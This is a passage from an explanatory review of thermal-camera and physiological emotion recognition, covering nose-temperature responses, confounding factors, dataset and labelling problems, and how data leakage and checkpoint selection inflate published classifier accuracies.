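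The effect was much less dependable in single trials. The nose cooled by about 0.25 °C at most, and the researchers found no response in 29% of trials. They found one in about 79% of emotional trials, but also in 54% of neutral ones. If half of all trials were neutral and we took any cooling of the nose as a sign of emotion, about 59% of the trials we picked out would be emotional. The size of the drop adds some information, but many drops had nothing to do with an emotional photograph.

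The method of measurement may explain some of the responses to neutral photographs. Kosonogov and colleagues measured the fall in temperature from a high point during the photographs to a later low point, but a temperature that varies at random also has high points followed by low ones. Because the method counted only falls, it could not show how often a nose became warmer.

Ordun and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Salazar-López and others showed still images to 120 people and found that highly arousing ones raised the temperature of the nose tip. The sample was five times the size of the one in Lille.

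Results from children are mixed. For *Emotion analysis in children through facial emissivity of infrared thermal imaging* (2019), Goulart, Valadão and colleagues showed five videos to 28 Brazilian children aged 7 to 11. The children's noses cooled during the videos meant to evoke disgust, fear and happiness but warmed during the one meant to evoke surprise. Arousal cannot easily explain the difference, since the children rated the surprise and fear videos equally arousing, at 5.7 out of 9. Ordun and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Goulart, in which 17 children met a robot. The thermal images suggested mostly happiness and surprise, which agreed with what the children said, but most children might report those feelings after meeting a friendly robot.

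The nose may have looked warmest during the surprise video because every child saw that video last. The researchers compared each video with three seconds of rest recorded before the first one, so a nose that slowly warmed during the 11-minute recording would have looked warmest during the last video, whatever it showed. This explanation is simpler than Goulart and colleagues' suggestion that a moment of fright widened the vessels in the nose.

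Slow warming of this kind does happen. *Assessing embodied interpersonal emotion regulation in somatic symptom disorders* (2015) followed two couples through periods of rest, anger and relaxation. The nose tip warmed over the session in three of the four people, while changes at the forehead were small.

The thermal images of the Brazilian children also show how movement can be mistaken for emotion. The right cheek cooled and the left cheek warmed during all five videos. Goulart and colleagues acknowledge that muscle movement and badly placed regions of interest may have caused this. They call their measurements "emissivity", which is a property of the skin's surface, but they measured pixel brightness. Blood flow changes the skin's temperature rather than its emissivity.

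Two other studies found warming in children under stress. Cardone and Merla describe an experiment in which mothers stopped playing with their babies, aged three to four months, and kept a blank face. The babies' noses and foreheads were warmer than when their mothers played with them and a toy, which the researchers took as a sign of parasympathetic activity. *How do young children respond to the distress of others?* (2026) found that the bridge of the nose warmed more when a familiar person was distressed than when that person was neutral, but the pattern reversed for unfamiliar people, and the overall statistical model narrowly missed significance.

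The two branches of the autonomic nervous system can explain part of the disagreement, since the nose cools or warms depending on which branch affects its blood vessels more. This does not help a detector much, because a rule that allows both directions can fit almost any result. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure the two branches separately and predict beforehand whether the nose will cool or warm.

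There is still more evidence that the face cools with arousal than that it warms. *Ear Thermography* reports that several studies have consistently found cooling at the nose tip, and *Machine Learning-Based Ear Thermal Imaging for Emotion Sensing* (2026) cites further studies with the same result. This evidence is good enough for comparing the average responses of groups in a laboratory, but it does not justify reading a warm nose as a sign of calm.

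### How quickly the nose responds

A detector has to link a change in temperature to the event that caused it, which is easier if the change comes quickly. *Detecting changes in facial temperature induced by a sudden auditory stimulus* (Sonkusare, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 2019) measured the delay between event and change in young adults in Brisbane. Each participant watched a calming video of ocean waves, and after 40 seconds loudspeakers played an unexpected gunshot. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heart activity and the temperature of the nose tip, cheeks and forehead.

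The nose tip was cooler in the ten seconds after the shot than before it. The cheeks showed a similar but statistically uncertain fall, and the forehead hardly changed. The thermal response began less than two seconds after the change in skin conductance. Heartbeats slowed at first, as is common in the seconds after a startling noise.

Earlier estimates of the delay ranged from 0.3 seconds to about 10 seconds. Sonkusare and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to differences in method. The shortest estimate came from comparing one moment before the stimulus with one moment after it, without a statistical test. The longest came from monkeys whose temperatures were recorded only every ten seconds, too infrequently to show a faster response.

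In Lille, the nose took about a minute to reach its lowest temperature. This is compatible with the Brisbane result, which describes when the nose begins to cool. The photographs also lasted 40 seconds, while the gunshot lasted one second. During the minute in which a nose cools, a person at work may read an alarming email, answer a colleague and start on a spreadsheet, and a detector that measures only temperature cannot identify which of these caused the cooling.

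The Brisbane experiment gives only a rough idea of the speed of an emotional response. Each person heard one shot, and a loud noise can startle someone who feels little else. The temperature also jumped up or down briefly just after the shot, possibly because people moved their heads. The analysis covers only 15 of the 20 participants because the software could not reliably track the other five faces.

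### Following a feeling through a film

Photographs and gunshots are brief stimuli, but a monitoring system would have to work for hours. Sonkusare, Breakspear and colleagues (2021) used a longer stimulus in *Data-driven analysis of facial thermal responses and multimodal physiological consistency among subjects*. They showed 20 people a 20-minute film, *The Butterfly Circus*, and analysed data from 17. Viewers found the film pleasant and emotionally intense.

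The researchers corrected for head movement, then used independent component analysis, which separates a recording into overlapping patterns, to find parts of the face whose temperature changed together. Three patterns appeared consistently, one at the nose, one across the cheeks and one linked to breathing. The cheek pattern rose and fell at the rate of normal breathing, so the researchers left it out of the later analysis. The nose pattern was largely free of this breathing rhythm.

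If the film moved viewers in a similar way and nose temperature reflected this, their noses should have warmed and cooled together, but they did so only slightly. The average correlation between two viewers' nose temperatures was 0.12, so one person's curve accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in another's. The match was better than chance, but far too weak to reveal what one viewer felt at a given moment.

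Skin conductance had a much higher average correlation, 0.50, but most of that came from a gradual fall at the start of the film, which many viewers shared. In the second half, the correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the nose. A common slow drift can look like a shared emotional response even if it has little to do with the story.

The nose also tended to be cooler when skin conductance was higher, as one would expect if both reflect sympathetic activity, but the correlation was only −0.18. Nose temperature was even more weakly linked to the expressions of the actors in the film, as rated by software. Viewers' noses were very slightly cooler when the actors looked happy and very slightly warmer when they looked angry, but each link explained less than half a percent of the variation in nose temperature. The ratings are also an imperfect guide to what viewers felt, since a viewer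 may feel sad while an actor smiles.

In a more encouraging study cited by Cardone and Merla, Engert and colleagues put healthy people through two standard stress tests and compared thermal images of the face with established measures such as heart rate and cortisol. The thermal changes were only weakly related to those measures, but they correlated with changes in mood, while the established measures did not. This suggests that facial temperature may carry some information about feelings that other signals don't. It also means that a thermal camera is not simply a contactless replacement for a heart monitor or a cortisol test.

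Machine learning may be able to extract more information from the same images by using the whole face. In *Development of Machine-Learning-Based Facial Thermal Image Analysis for Dynamic Emotion Sensing*, Tang, Sato and Kawanishi (2025) recorded 20 young Japanese adults as they watched five film clips, chosen to evoke anger, sadness, contentment, amusement and no particular emotion. The participants then watched the clips again and moved a mouse continuously to show how aroused they had felt the first time.

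Software aligned every thermal image with a standard three-dimensional face. The researchers then trained several programs to estimate arousal and tested them only on people whose data were not used in training. All the programs did better than chance. Estimates from four machine-learning models that used the whole face matched the ratings more closely than simpler calculations based on the nose tip or four regions of the face. In the example Tang and colleagues show, from one participant, predicted and reported arousal had a correlation of 0.57.

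To see what the best model relied on, the researchers examined how each part of the face affected its predictions. The model estimated higher arousal when the tip of the nose was cooler, and the relation was nearly linear. Forehead and cheek temperatures also affected the estimate, but weakly and irregularly. This pattern agrees with the physiology, which suggests that the model used blood flow at least partly.

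The model may also have used facial movement. A thermal image shows an open mouth and raised cheeks, so a model could learn to recognise laughter and predict high arousal without measuring blood flow. Like the classifier of Simhon and colleagues, it may also have learned features of the particular clips, since everyone watched the same ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for breathing or subtle muscle activity, and that new films and independent measures such as skin conductance are needed. A useful test would be a film that frightens viewers without changing their expressions.

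### What else changes the temperature of a face

Factors other than emotion can easily produce a quarter-degree change that looks like an emotional response. *Thermal Infrared Imaging to Evaluate Emotional Competences in Nursing Students* (2020) describes an experiment with one participant, whose face cooled after stimuli for love, happiness and sadness. The room also cooled by 1 °C during the study and, according to the paper, this may be why the participant's face cooled.

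Mental effort may also cool the nose, and it is harder to rule out than a cold room. Cardone and Merla describe an experiment in which drivers' noses were cooler in a simulator than before they started, and seemed to cool further when the drivers did an additional mental task during a simulated city drive. The forehead showed no significant effect. A person whose nose cools at a desk may therefore only be concentrating, which is again the problem of reverse inference.

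The table shows whether each of the main rival causes usually warms or cools the face. For several of them, the direction depends on the person, the dose or the time that has passed.

| Cause | Usual effect on the face or its image | In a laboratory | In an office or station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder room | Cools the skin, especially the nose | Steady temperature and time to adjust | Doors, heating and weather change it |
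| Airflow and sunlight | Draughts cool the skin; sunlight warms it | No vents or windows near the person | Hard to prevent |
| Humid air | Slows evaporation, so sweat cools less | Steady humidity | Partly controllable indoors |
| Exercise | Often cools the face at first and warms it later | Rest beforehand | People climb stairs or run for trains |
| Alcohol | Usually warms the skin | Abstinence for hours | Unknown to the operator |
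| Caffeine and tobacco | Often cool the nose | Abstinence for hours | Common during any working day |
| Time of day | Warms or cools, depending on the hour | Sessions at similar times | Monitoring runs all day |
| Illness | Fever usually warms the face; a blocked nose alters breathing | Screening questions | Unknown without health data |
| Mental effort | Usually cools the nose | A comparison task without emotion | Part of the job |
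| Glasses | Hide the skin and often look cooler than it | Exclusion or removal | Many people need them |
| Head movement | Either direction, as the region slips | Chin rest or tracking | Constant |
| Open mouth | Exposes warm surfaces and alters airflow at the nostrils | Instructions not to talk | Talking is normal |

Laboratories try hard to exclude these influences. In Lille, the students sat with their chins on a support and their foreheads against a bar, in a room at 24 °C, after 20 minutes of adjustment and a morning without coffee, tobacco or alcohol. Filippini and colleagues kept the room within 1 °C of 23 °C and asked participants to avoid vigorous exercise, caffeine and alcohol for four hours, and not to wear make-up or moisturiser. These controls make a result about emotion more believable, but the result then describes people under unusual conditions.

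Researchers can also leave out people whose faces are hard to measure. In Mexico, Jaramillo-Quintanar and colleagues reduced their sample from 196 people to 152 by applying exclusion rules that covered glasses, beards and hair on the forehead. A camera in a station has to measure everyone who walks past, including people wearing masks, which cover the nose and have a lower emissivity than skin.

In an office, unlike in a station, the system can record the same worker for weeks and establish that person's usual facial temperature range. It still cannot distinguish a drop caused by an argument from one caused by coffee or the air conditioning. A wall thermometer would detect changes in the room's temperature but would miss a draught at one desk.

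A camera in a station may record a person for only a few seconds, with no earlier recording for comparison. It would have to rely on absolute temperature, as fever cameras do, but this varies far too much between people to indicate emotion. Following passengers for longer would not solve the problem. Suppose someone comes in from the cold and their nose warms by 3 °C over 15 minutes, or 0.2 °C a minute. A fright that would otherwise cool the nose by 0.25 °C in one minute would then cool it by only 0.05 °C, close to the limit of what a good camera can detect. The nose of a calm passenger who stepped from a heated train onto a cold platform would cool much more.

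Comparing the nose with the forehead would remove any error that affects the whole image equally, but not the effect of the weather, because cold air cools the nose much more than the forehead.

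## What is in the datasets, and who decided which emotion was present?

A classifier can learn only the differences in its training recordings. If the people in the "angry" recordings were acting, it will learn to recognise acting, however good the camera is. In a 2020 review, Ordun and colleagues examined the recordings used in thermal emotion recognition. Governments had begun to use thermal cameras to screen people for Covid-19, and Ordun's team expected researchers would soon want to screen for emotion as well.

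### What the 2020 review found

The review lists 17 face datasets, dated from 2002 to 2019. Three contain only near-infrared images, which record reflected light rather than heat. Four have no emotion labels, and for another four the reviewers could not find out how many emotions the labels covered. Two datasets were publicly downloadable, and nine required permission from their owners.

Ten of the 17 datasets contain only posed expressions, two contain both posed and spontaneous ones, and three contain only spontaneous ones. Of those last three, only the Kotani Thermal Facial Emotion (KTFE) dataset definitely has emotion labels. It covers seven emotions in 26 people.

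The KTFE participants watched emotional videos, so their reactions, though described as "spontaneous", count as induced under the definitions in *Affective State Recognition Using Thermal-Based Imaging* (Al Qudah, Mohamed and Lutfi, 2021). That paper calls a reaction spontaneous only if the person does not know that a camera is recording them, and induced if a researcher provokes it.

The list also omits BP4D+, which *CAST-Phys* (2025) dates to 2016. According to *Macro- and Micro-Expressions Facial Datasets*, BP4D+ contains thermal video, ordinary video and contact-sensor readings from 140 people, recorded during tasks meant to provoke ten reactions, including embarrassment, startle and physical pain. Elicited thermal data were therefore scarce in 2020, but less scarce than the review suggests.

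Ordun and colleagues also collected the best accuracy that each of eleven AI papers reported. The table shows eight of these results. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing if all possible answers were equally common.

| What the model had to recognise | Dataset | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed expressions | RGB-D-T, 51 people, five expressions | 99.4% | 20% |
| Posed expressions | Iris, 30 people, three expressions | 96.7% | 33% |
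| Posed expressions | Tufts, 113 people, five expressions | 96.2% | 20% |
| Several spontaneous emotions | The researchers' own | 89.7% | Unknown |
| Stress or no stress, from the nose | The researchers' own | 85.6% | 50% |
| Mental workload | The researchers' own | 81.0% | Unknown |
| High or low valence during emotional videos | USTC-NVIE | 62.9% | 50% |
| Five levels of pain | The researchers' own | 18.3% | 20% |

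All four papers that gave an accuracy for posed expressions reported more than 92%. Results for other states ranged from 18% to 90%. These results are not directly comparable, because the papers also differed in the number of possible answers and in how they tested their models. Two results for unposed states are above 85%, so a high score does not require posed expressions.

The pain result, which is worse than guessing, is based on Aalborg University's *Multimodal Intensity Pain (MIntPAIN)* dataset. The dataset contains recordings of 20 people who received electrical stimulation of their muscles. The labels indicate the level of stimulation, so two people who received the same level share a label even if it hurt one of them much more.

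### How a model can learn the expression and miss the feeling

Suppose volunteers smile, frown and open their mouths in mock surprise in front of a thermal camera. In the images, an open mouth appears as a warm patch, and a smile changes the outline of the cheeks. Mouth shape differs between the expressions in nearly every image and covers many pixels, so it is an excellent clue to which expression a volunteer is making.

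A quarter-degree drop in nose temperature would be a much fainter clue, and it may be absent, since a volunteer who acts surprised may not feel surprised. The model could score close to 100% without using temperature as a sign of emotion. It would then label a polite smile "happy" and a frightened person with a still face "neutral".

Ekman, Levenson and Friesen reported in 1983 that acting an expression changes the body too, which could be used to defend posed data. But resting nose temperature varies so much between people that a model could hardly detect such an effect in a single image, and it could classify the image without it.

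Researchers could test for this by training the same model on ordinary photographs taken at the same moment. If it did equally well, the heat of the face would have added nothing. Of the 17 datasets, 11 have the paired images this test requires, but the one from RWTH Aachen University, which labels eight expressions, does not. Ordun and colleagues instead want paired signals so that a model can combine them. They cite an experiment from 2000 in which Yoshitomi and colleagues combined thermal images, ordinary images and voice recordings from 21 people and classified emotions with 85% accuracy.

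### What else the recordings lack

Many datasets are also badly suited to capturing the skin's slow response. Iris, the source of two of the high scores on posed expressions, contains no video, and a picture taken at the height of an expression may come before the nose has cooled. Video doesn't solve the problem if the emotional clips are shown too close together. USTC-NVIE left only one to two minutes between them, which the KTFE paper criticised as too short for viewers to return to a neutral state. If that is right, some of the heat pattern labelled with one emotion was caused by the previous clip.

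A posed dataset also labels each face with a single emotion. Ordun and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which Gross and Levenson showed 85 people a medical film of an arm amputation. The viewers reported mixed feelings, most of which a single label such as "disgust" would have left out. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) similarly criticises the use of actors, because they tend to exaggerate one emotion, while everyday expressions are messier.

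Other people are usually missing from the recordings as well. The review cites a study by Ebisch and colleagues in which mothers watched their children in distress, and the temperature of the mothers' noses followed that of the children's. A model cannot learn about such reactions from recordings of someone alone with a screen, even though offices and stations are full of other people.

Poor documentation makes all these faults harder to detect. The reviewers compared the set-up of ten experiments and found no reported room temperature for four of them. For the Tufts dataset, they found no report of either the room temperature or a rest period before recording. If a team recorded all its "sad" faces on a cold morning, a model could learn to associate cooler skin with sadness, and nobody could discover this from a paper that left out the temperature. No code had been released for any of the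 eleven AI papers.

Ordun and colleagues doubted that anyone would soon fund a single dataset without these faults. They proposed instead that researchers gather the existing datasets in one place and record each one's camera, stimulus and social setting, and whether the emotions were posed.

### Datasets released since

Posed data remain common. Abuhussein, Darwish and Hassanien (2024), in *Exploring Thermography Technology*, published thermal images of volunteers with happy, sad, angry, surprised and neutral faces. The researchers told volunteers to show anger by forcing their eyes open and clenching their jaws. They gave these instructions so that the images would accurately represent emotional states, which they reasoned affect the temperature of the face. But the instructions control the volunteers' muscles rather than their emotional states, and clenching can itself warm the skin over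 the jaw, so even a real rise in temperature might come from the acting. The researchers list the simulated expressions as a weakness.

The files have other problems. They are still pictures of 160 × 120 pixels in five colour schemes, so the same temperature can appear in different colours. The image counts are also inconsistent, so someone who downloads the collection cannot tell whether it is complete. The paper gives a total of 2,485 emotion images, but its figures for the five emotions add up to 2,401. It gives the size of the whole collection as 6,823 images in one place and 7,750 in another, while the public record, *Comprehensive Facial Thermal Dataset*, lists 2,250.

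Newer releases fix some of the faults that Ordun and colleagues described. *TFD68*, from Heriot-Watt University, has 28,496 thermal images of 137 people, each with a temperature map and a matching ordinary photograph. Its labels still describe expressions. Its makers restrict access to non-commercial research because the faces are identifiable. The University of the West of Scotland's *UWSTF* (2025) contains low-resolution thermal images of expressions for research on cheap sensors.

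*ThermVision-DB* (Farooq, Shariff and Corcoran, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of AI system that can generate pictures from text descriptions, to produce both the thermal faces and their expressions. Such images protect privacy and may help to train software that finds faces in thermal pictures. They cannot show how a feeling changes skin temperature, because the faces do not belong to real people experiencing emotions.

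Some teams have provoked reactions instead. *Reading Between the Heat* (2023) describes thermal video and electrodermal recordings of 32 students during stressful and non-stressful tasks. A much larger collection, from Ben-Gurion University, appears to be the one that Simhon and colleagues analysed. According to *Emotion Classification Based on Pulsatile Images Extracted from Short Facial Videos*, each participant watched 150 clips, which gave 16,500 videos of faces. The clips came in blocks of five with the same intended emotion. A response that develops slowly therefore has time to build up, but it can also carry over into the next block.

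### Who chooses the label

Someone still has to decide which emotion a recording shows. The simplest method is to label people by what they were shown. If a researcher classifies a film clip as sad, everyone who watches it is labelled "sad". A model trained on such labels predicts which type of clip or task a person was exposed to. This matches the person's emotion only if people react as intended, and Adra and colleagues note that they often report something else.

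*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 datasets of sweat and pulse recordings. Eight take their labels from the stimulus or task, ten from participants' own reports and one from expert observers. To make the datasets comparable, the team converted every label into high or low arousal and positive or negative valence, which took a good deal of judgement. For example, they counted hard memory exercises as unpleasant and easy ones as pleasant, whatever the participants thought of them. One of the task-labelled datasets records people lifting a chair, greeting, gesticulating, jumping, walking and running. The best model's F1 score for arousal on this dataset was 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A model could do well on this dataset by detecting physical effort, without any information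 about emotion.

Researchers sometimes label recordings by the stimulus even when they have a better option, such as participants' own ratings. For the *Emognition dataset* (Saganowski, Komoszyńska and colleagues, 2022), 43 people rated their emotions after every film clip. Singh and colleagues still labelled the recordings by clip, treating disgust as low arousal and surprise as negative.

Participants' own reports come closer to what they felt, but a model trained on them predicts how a person would answer a particular question at a particular time. That answer depends on the question's wording and on the person's memory, vocabulary and willingness to admit a feeling. The *Affec multimodal dataset* records separately which emotion people saw in a video and which they felt, since a viewer can recognise grief on a screen without grieving.

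Self-reports can also lose their meaning when researchers turn them into labels. In one of the 19 datasets, hospital nurses reported stressful events during the pandemic. Singh and colleagues labelled the rest of the time as calm and pleasant, so a nurse who was exhausted but did not report it would count as content. In another dataset, people rated films continuously with a joystick, and the team labelled every segment below the average valence as negative, so a mildly pleasant segment among very pleasant ones would count as negative.

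The remaining option is to ask outside raters. A model trained on their labels predicts what an onlooker would conclude from someone's behaviour. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) separates this task from inferring a felt emotion, which nobody can observe directly. Raters are a reasonable source of labels for recognising smiles, but a poor one for a system marketed as detecting emotions that don't show on the face. In the experiment by Simhon and colleagues, human judges did no better than chance at recognising fear from the face, so a model trained on their labels would have learned their mistakes.

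### Why models do better on some labels

Models often predict stimulus labels more accurately than self-reports. *LibEMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that combine EEG with other signals. On SEED, a dataset in which the film clip determines whether the label is positive, neutral or negative, the best model was right 82% of the time when trained and tested on the same person. On DEAP, whose participants rated music videos themselves, the best results were 59% for valence and 62% for arousal, even though each had only two possible answers.

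Liu and colleagues conclude that bodily signals fit "objective, discrete labels" better than subjective ratings, but their own results give reason to doubt this. SEED-V also takes its labels from film clips, which cover five emotions, and the best program scored only 35% on it in the same kind of test. Six of the nine programs tested did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Labels that are the same for everyone may be easier to predict because a model can pick up traces of the clip itself, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

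The most direct comparison uses different labels for the same recordings. In *MAD*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) showed 16 film clips to 18 participants and collected labels from three groups: 50 people who judged the clips, the participants themselves, and ten observers of the participants' faces. With four emotions to choose from, an EEG classifier matched the clip labels 91% of the time, but a classifier trained on the participants' reports matched those reports only 41% of the time.

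The unexplained fall in accuracy from about 91% on the clip labels to 41% on the participants' reports is weak evidence that the model recognises films rather than feelings, because the reported figures are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues report that the labels and the reports agreed in 89% of cases. A classifier that is wrong about 9% of the labels can therefore be wrong about at most 9% + 11% = 20% of the reports, so it should match at least 80% of them. Disagreement between the labels and the reports cannot explain a fall to 41%. Guo and colleagues point to differences between individuals, but they trained and tested each classifier on one person. Something else must be responsible, perhaps how they converted the reports into four categories.

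Singh and colleagues tested whether models trained on one type of label also worked on another. Models trained on stimulus labels reached an F1 of at most 0.63 on self-report datasets, but 0.87 on the one dataset labelled by experts. That dataset covered only 38 people in digital job interviews, and several methods did very well on it, so the result doesn't justify preferring expert labels in general.

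### "Stress" and "amusement" in WESAD

In WESAD, the dataset from the Bosch experiment, each one-word label refers to a whole activity. Schmidt and colleagues recruited 17 people and had usable recordings from 15. "Baseline" was 20 minutes with magazines, "amusement" was eleven funny video clips lasting about six and a half minutes in total, and "stress" was the speech and arithmetic test, which took about ten minutes.

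In each of these conditions, about half the participants stood and half sat, so a classifier could not separate stress from amusement by detecting posture. Half the participants took the stress test before watching the videos and half took it after, which reduces the effect of order.

Speech still coincides with stress. UBFC-Phys, a dataset of 56 people, could help to separate the two, since its speaking task was either a job interview or a description of a holiday. But Singh and colleagues labelled the whole speaking phase as high arousal and unpleasant, apparently including the holiday descriptions. Exercise, another possible cause of the same body signals, is easier to include in a dataset. *Stress Detection from Multimodal* (2025) presents a dataset that labels exercise separately. Accuracy was 89% for distinguishing stress from baseline, and 82% when the model also had to recognise exercise.

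In the Bosch questionnaires, participants reported more engagement and worry than distress, so "stress" was a mixture of states. Their positive feelings, meaning energy and concentration, rose from 25.5 at baseline to 31.3 after the stress test, on a scale from 10 to 50. A model trained on these recordings may therefore respond to people who are absorbed in a demanding task, even if they enjoy it.

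"Amusement" was much harder to detect. The best classifier for all three labels was right about 80% of the time overall, but it recognised only 35% of the time windows from the funny videos and classified 54% as baseline. Schmidt and colleagues explain that amusement changes the body only slightly and that participants did not report feeling very different from when they were reading.

Researchers who reuse a dataset can assign their own emotion labels to its recordings. Singh and colleagues labelled the valence of the magazine reading in WESAD "negative" because they thought people may have been anxious about what was coming. But the participants' own valence ratings for that period were much closer to those for the funny videos than to those for the stress test. With this label, WESAD produced the highest valence score of all 19 datasets, an F1 of 0.98.

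## Why are the published accuracies so high?

A classifier's reported accuracy depends heavily on how developers divide their recordings between training and testing. In *Sneaky emotions*, Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023) used one neural network and one set of EEG recordings and changed only this division. Accuracy at telling positive from negative valence ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to nearly 90%.

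Differences like this usually come from data leakage, where information about the test data reaches the model during training or influences which model the developers choose. The model then gets test answers right for reasons that would not apply to a new recording. Most of the evidence on leakage in emotion recognition comes from EEG, where many teams use the same few public datasets.

### Windows cut from one recording

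The DEAP dataset contains EEG from 32 people who each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated how they felt after each one. Forty recordings per person are too few to train most models, so researchers cut them into shorter windows. One-second windows give 2,400 examples per person, each labelled with the rating for the whole video.

These examples are not independent. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that recordings made close together in time share slow drifts, changes in the electrical contact with the skin, and the brain's background state. Suppose the signal from one electrode drifts upwards during a session and reads 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 in three consecutive one-second windows of a video the viewer liked. If a developer shuffles all the windows and the middle one ends up in the test data, a program can find the training windows with the closest readings, 5.1 and 5.3,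 and copy their label. The label will be right, but the program will have identified only when the window was recorded.

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on DEAP in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*. Their classifier labelled each test window as high or low valence, using the most common label among the five most similar training windows. With shuffled windows, accuracy was about 53% when each video counted as one example, passed 90% when they cut each video into six windows, and came close to 100% with 60. When they instead kept all the windows from each video together, in either the training set or the test set, accuracy stayed near 52% however many windows they cut.

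They also put the electrodes on a watermelon. They took 40 one-minute stretches from an hour of recording and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. The signal could not have been related to the labels, yet accuracy on shuffled windows rose much as it had with people.

For *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from ten watermelons and arranged the data like DEAP, with four possible labels. A small neural network chose the right label 89% of the time on shuffled windows, but only 25% of the time, the same as guessing, on stretches it had not been trained on. The network could also identify which of the 40 stretches a window came from 97% of the time. A program that can do this can label shuffled windows by storing one label per stretch. Results were similar for EEG from people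 listening to speech. The labels had nothing to do with what they heard, but accuracy was 74% on shuffled windows and 25% on new stretches.

Xu and colleagues found that high accuracy was still possible in every frequency band, although some researchers have argued that these time effects are small or that filtering out slow drift removes them. Brain rhythms can stay correlated for several minutes at the same frequencies as the brain's response to a video, so a filter that removed those rhythms would also remove the response.

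Keeping whole videos together may not be enough if a researcher shows several clips with the same label in a row. The training data can then include clips with the same label as a test clip, recorded just before or after it. Simhon and colleagues appear to have used recordings made in such blocks, but they tested on people who were not in the training data, which avoids this leak.

Developers could reply that a real product may well have earlier recordings of its wearer. That is a good reason to train on data from the same person, but the training data still shouldn't come from the same minute as the test data, because a wristband estimating how someone feels at 10:15 has no labels for how they felt one second before and one second after.

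Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues first tested their network on people who were absent from the training data, and it did no better than chance. As they moved more and more of those people's other windows into training, accuracy rose steadily. It rose further with shorter windows, which resemble each other more, and with overlapping windows, which could put part of the same signal in both the training and test data.

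### Four errors in 101 papers

Khan and colleagues also checked how often researchers make such mistakes. They selected 101 journal articles from 2017 to 2023 that recognised emotions from DEAP's EEG recordings, favouring the most cited. Two of the team assessed each article independently, and the whole group settled disagreements. They looked for four errors:

| Error | Papers with the error | Papers too vague to judge |
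|---|---|---|
| Windows from the same recording in training and test data | 58 | 4 |
| Model settings adjusted with the help of test data | 33 | 13 |
| Features selected or combined using all the data | 27 | 8 |
| Best features or model picked by test score | 31 | Not reported |

Of the 101 papers, 88 (87%) contained at least one error, and 46 contained two or more. Errors were especially common in selecting or combining features. Only two of the 37 papers that included this step clearly used the training data alone for it.

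The team relied mostly on the papers' descriptions of their methods, since only eight linked to code and most of those links were incomplete. Some verdicts may therefore be wrong. The figure of 87% describes much-cited EEG papers on one dataset, and the rate may differ elsewhere. But the most common error raised accuracy from 53% to almost 100% in the experiment, so it could easily explain many of the highest published scores.

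Errors in choosing features and settings are harder to spot than shuffled windows. Measuring the strength of the EEG signal in four frequency bands at 32 electrodes gives 128 numbers for each video. Some of these will differ between liked and disliked videos by chance. A developer who uses all 40 videos, including the test videos, to choose the most useful numbers will pick some that fit the test videos only by chance. Khan and colleagues got 77% accuracy for valence this way, compared with 62% when they chose features using only the training videos. On the watermelon data, the same mistake raised accuracy from 47% to 64%.

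Choosing settings by test score had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 63% to 84% for valence and from 50.5% to about 78% for the watermelon. The gain was so large because each person's test data contained only 12 videos. If a developer tries 20 useless settings, each no better than a coin toss for every video, the best will get about nine of the 12 right on average, or 76%. Real settings tend to make similar mistakes, so it may take more than 20 to reach that score, but a computer can easily try hundreds.

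Reporting habits made inflated results harder to notice. Among papers that published test scores for several versions of their method, the best and worst versions differed by as much as 49.7 percentage points. Khan and colleagues also examined 21 papers that compared their own accuracy with earlier work. Only four mentioned a result better than their own, and 13 left out at least three better results that had already been published. A team that tested its model properly and got 60% would have looked weak in such a comparison, which may have helped the errors spread.

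### Choosing the best moment in training

A neural network learns in rounds called epochs, and developers usually save a copy of it, called a checkpoint, after each one. If they report the checkpoint with the highest test score, they benefit from luck in the same way as someone who tries many settings and reports the best result.

Liu and colleagues, who built the LibEMER benchmark, say that most studies in their area report the peak test score and set aside no separate data for choosing the model. They warn that this exaggerates performance, though they don't call it leakage because the network never trains on the test data. A sound procedure uses separate data for training, for choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and for the final test. The data used to choose between checkpoints is called validation data.

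Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the gain from choosing the best checkpoint carries over to other data. They used the SEED dataset, in which 15 people watched film clips. They set aside two small groups of clips, chose the best checkpoint on one group and tested it on the other, then swapped the groups. When they chose from 80 checkpoints instead of five, one type of network scored 6.2 points higher on the clips used for choosing. On the other clips its score fell by 1.2 points, a change small enough to be due to chance, so almost all of the extra gain in this experiment was luck.

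The result was different when the researchers trained the network on one session and tested it on another. Across SEED and two related datasets, choosing from more checkpoints raised the score by 8 to 9 points on the clips used for choosing and by 2.8 to 4.5 points on the other clips. Some checkpoints apparently suited the new session better, but the researchers could find them only by using labelled clips from that session, which a product in use would not have. When they chose checkpoints with data from a separate session, choosing from more of them brought no clear benefit. A second, simpler network kept a clear gain on only one of the three datasets.

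A high score chosen this way is not always pure luck, but it can't show how well the model would do without access to the answers.

Liu and colleagues compared published accuracies with what they could obtain themselves. They selected 21 methods that combine EEG with other signals and kept ten whose published results they could reproduce to within 10% by following the original procedures. They then ran those ten under common rules, with a three-part division of the data. The table shows six of the results, all for models trained and tested on the same people:

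| Method | Dataset | Published accuracy | Reproduced accuracy | Accuracy under common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAF | SEED, three emotions | 96% | 88% | 52% |
| BDDAE | SEED, three emotions | 89% | 80% | 79% |
| DCCA_AM | SEED-V, five emotions | 85% | 77% | 35% |
| G2G | SEED-V, five emotions | 84% | 82% | 26% |
| HetEmotionNet | DEAP, high or low valence | 98% | 88% | 56% |
| CMCM | DEAP, high or low valence | 80% | 82% | 56% |

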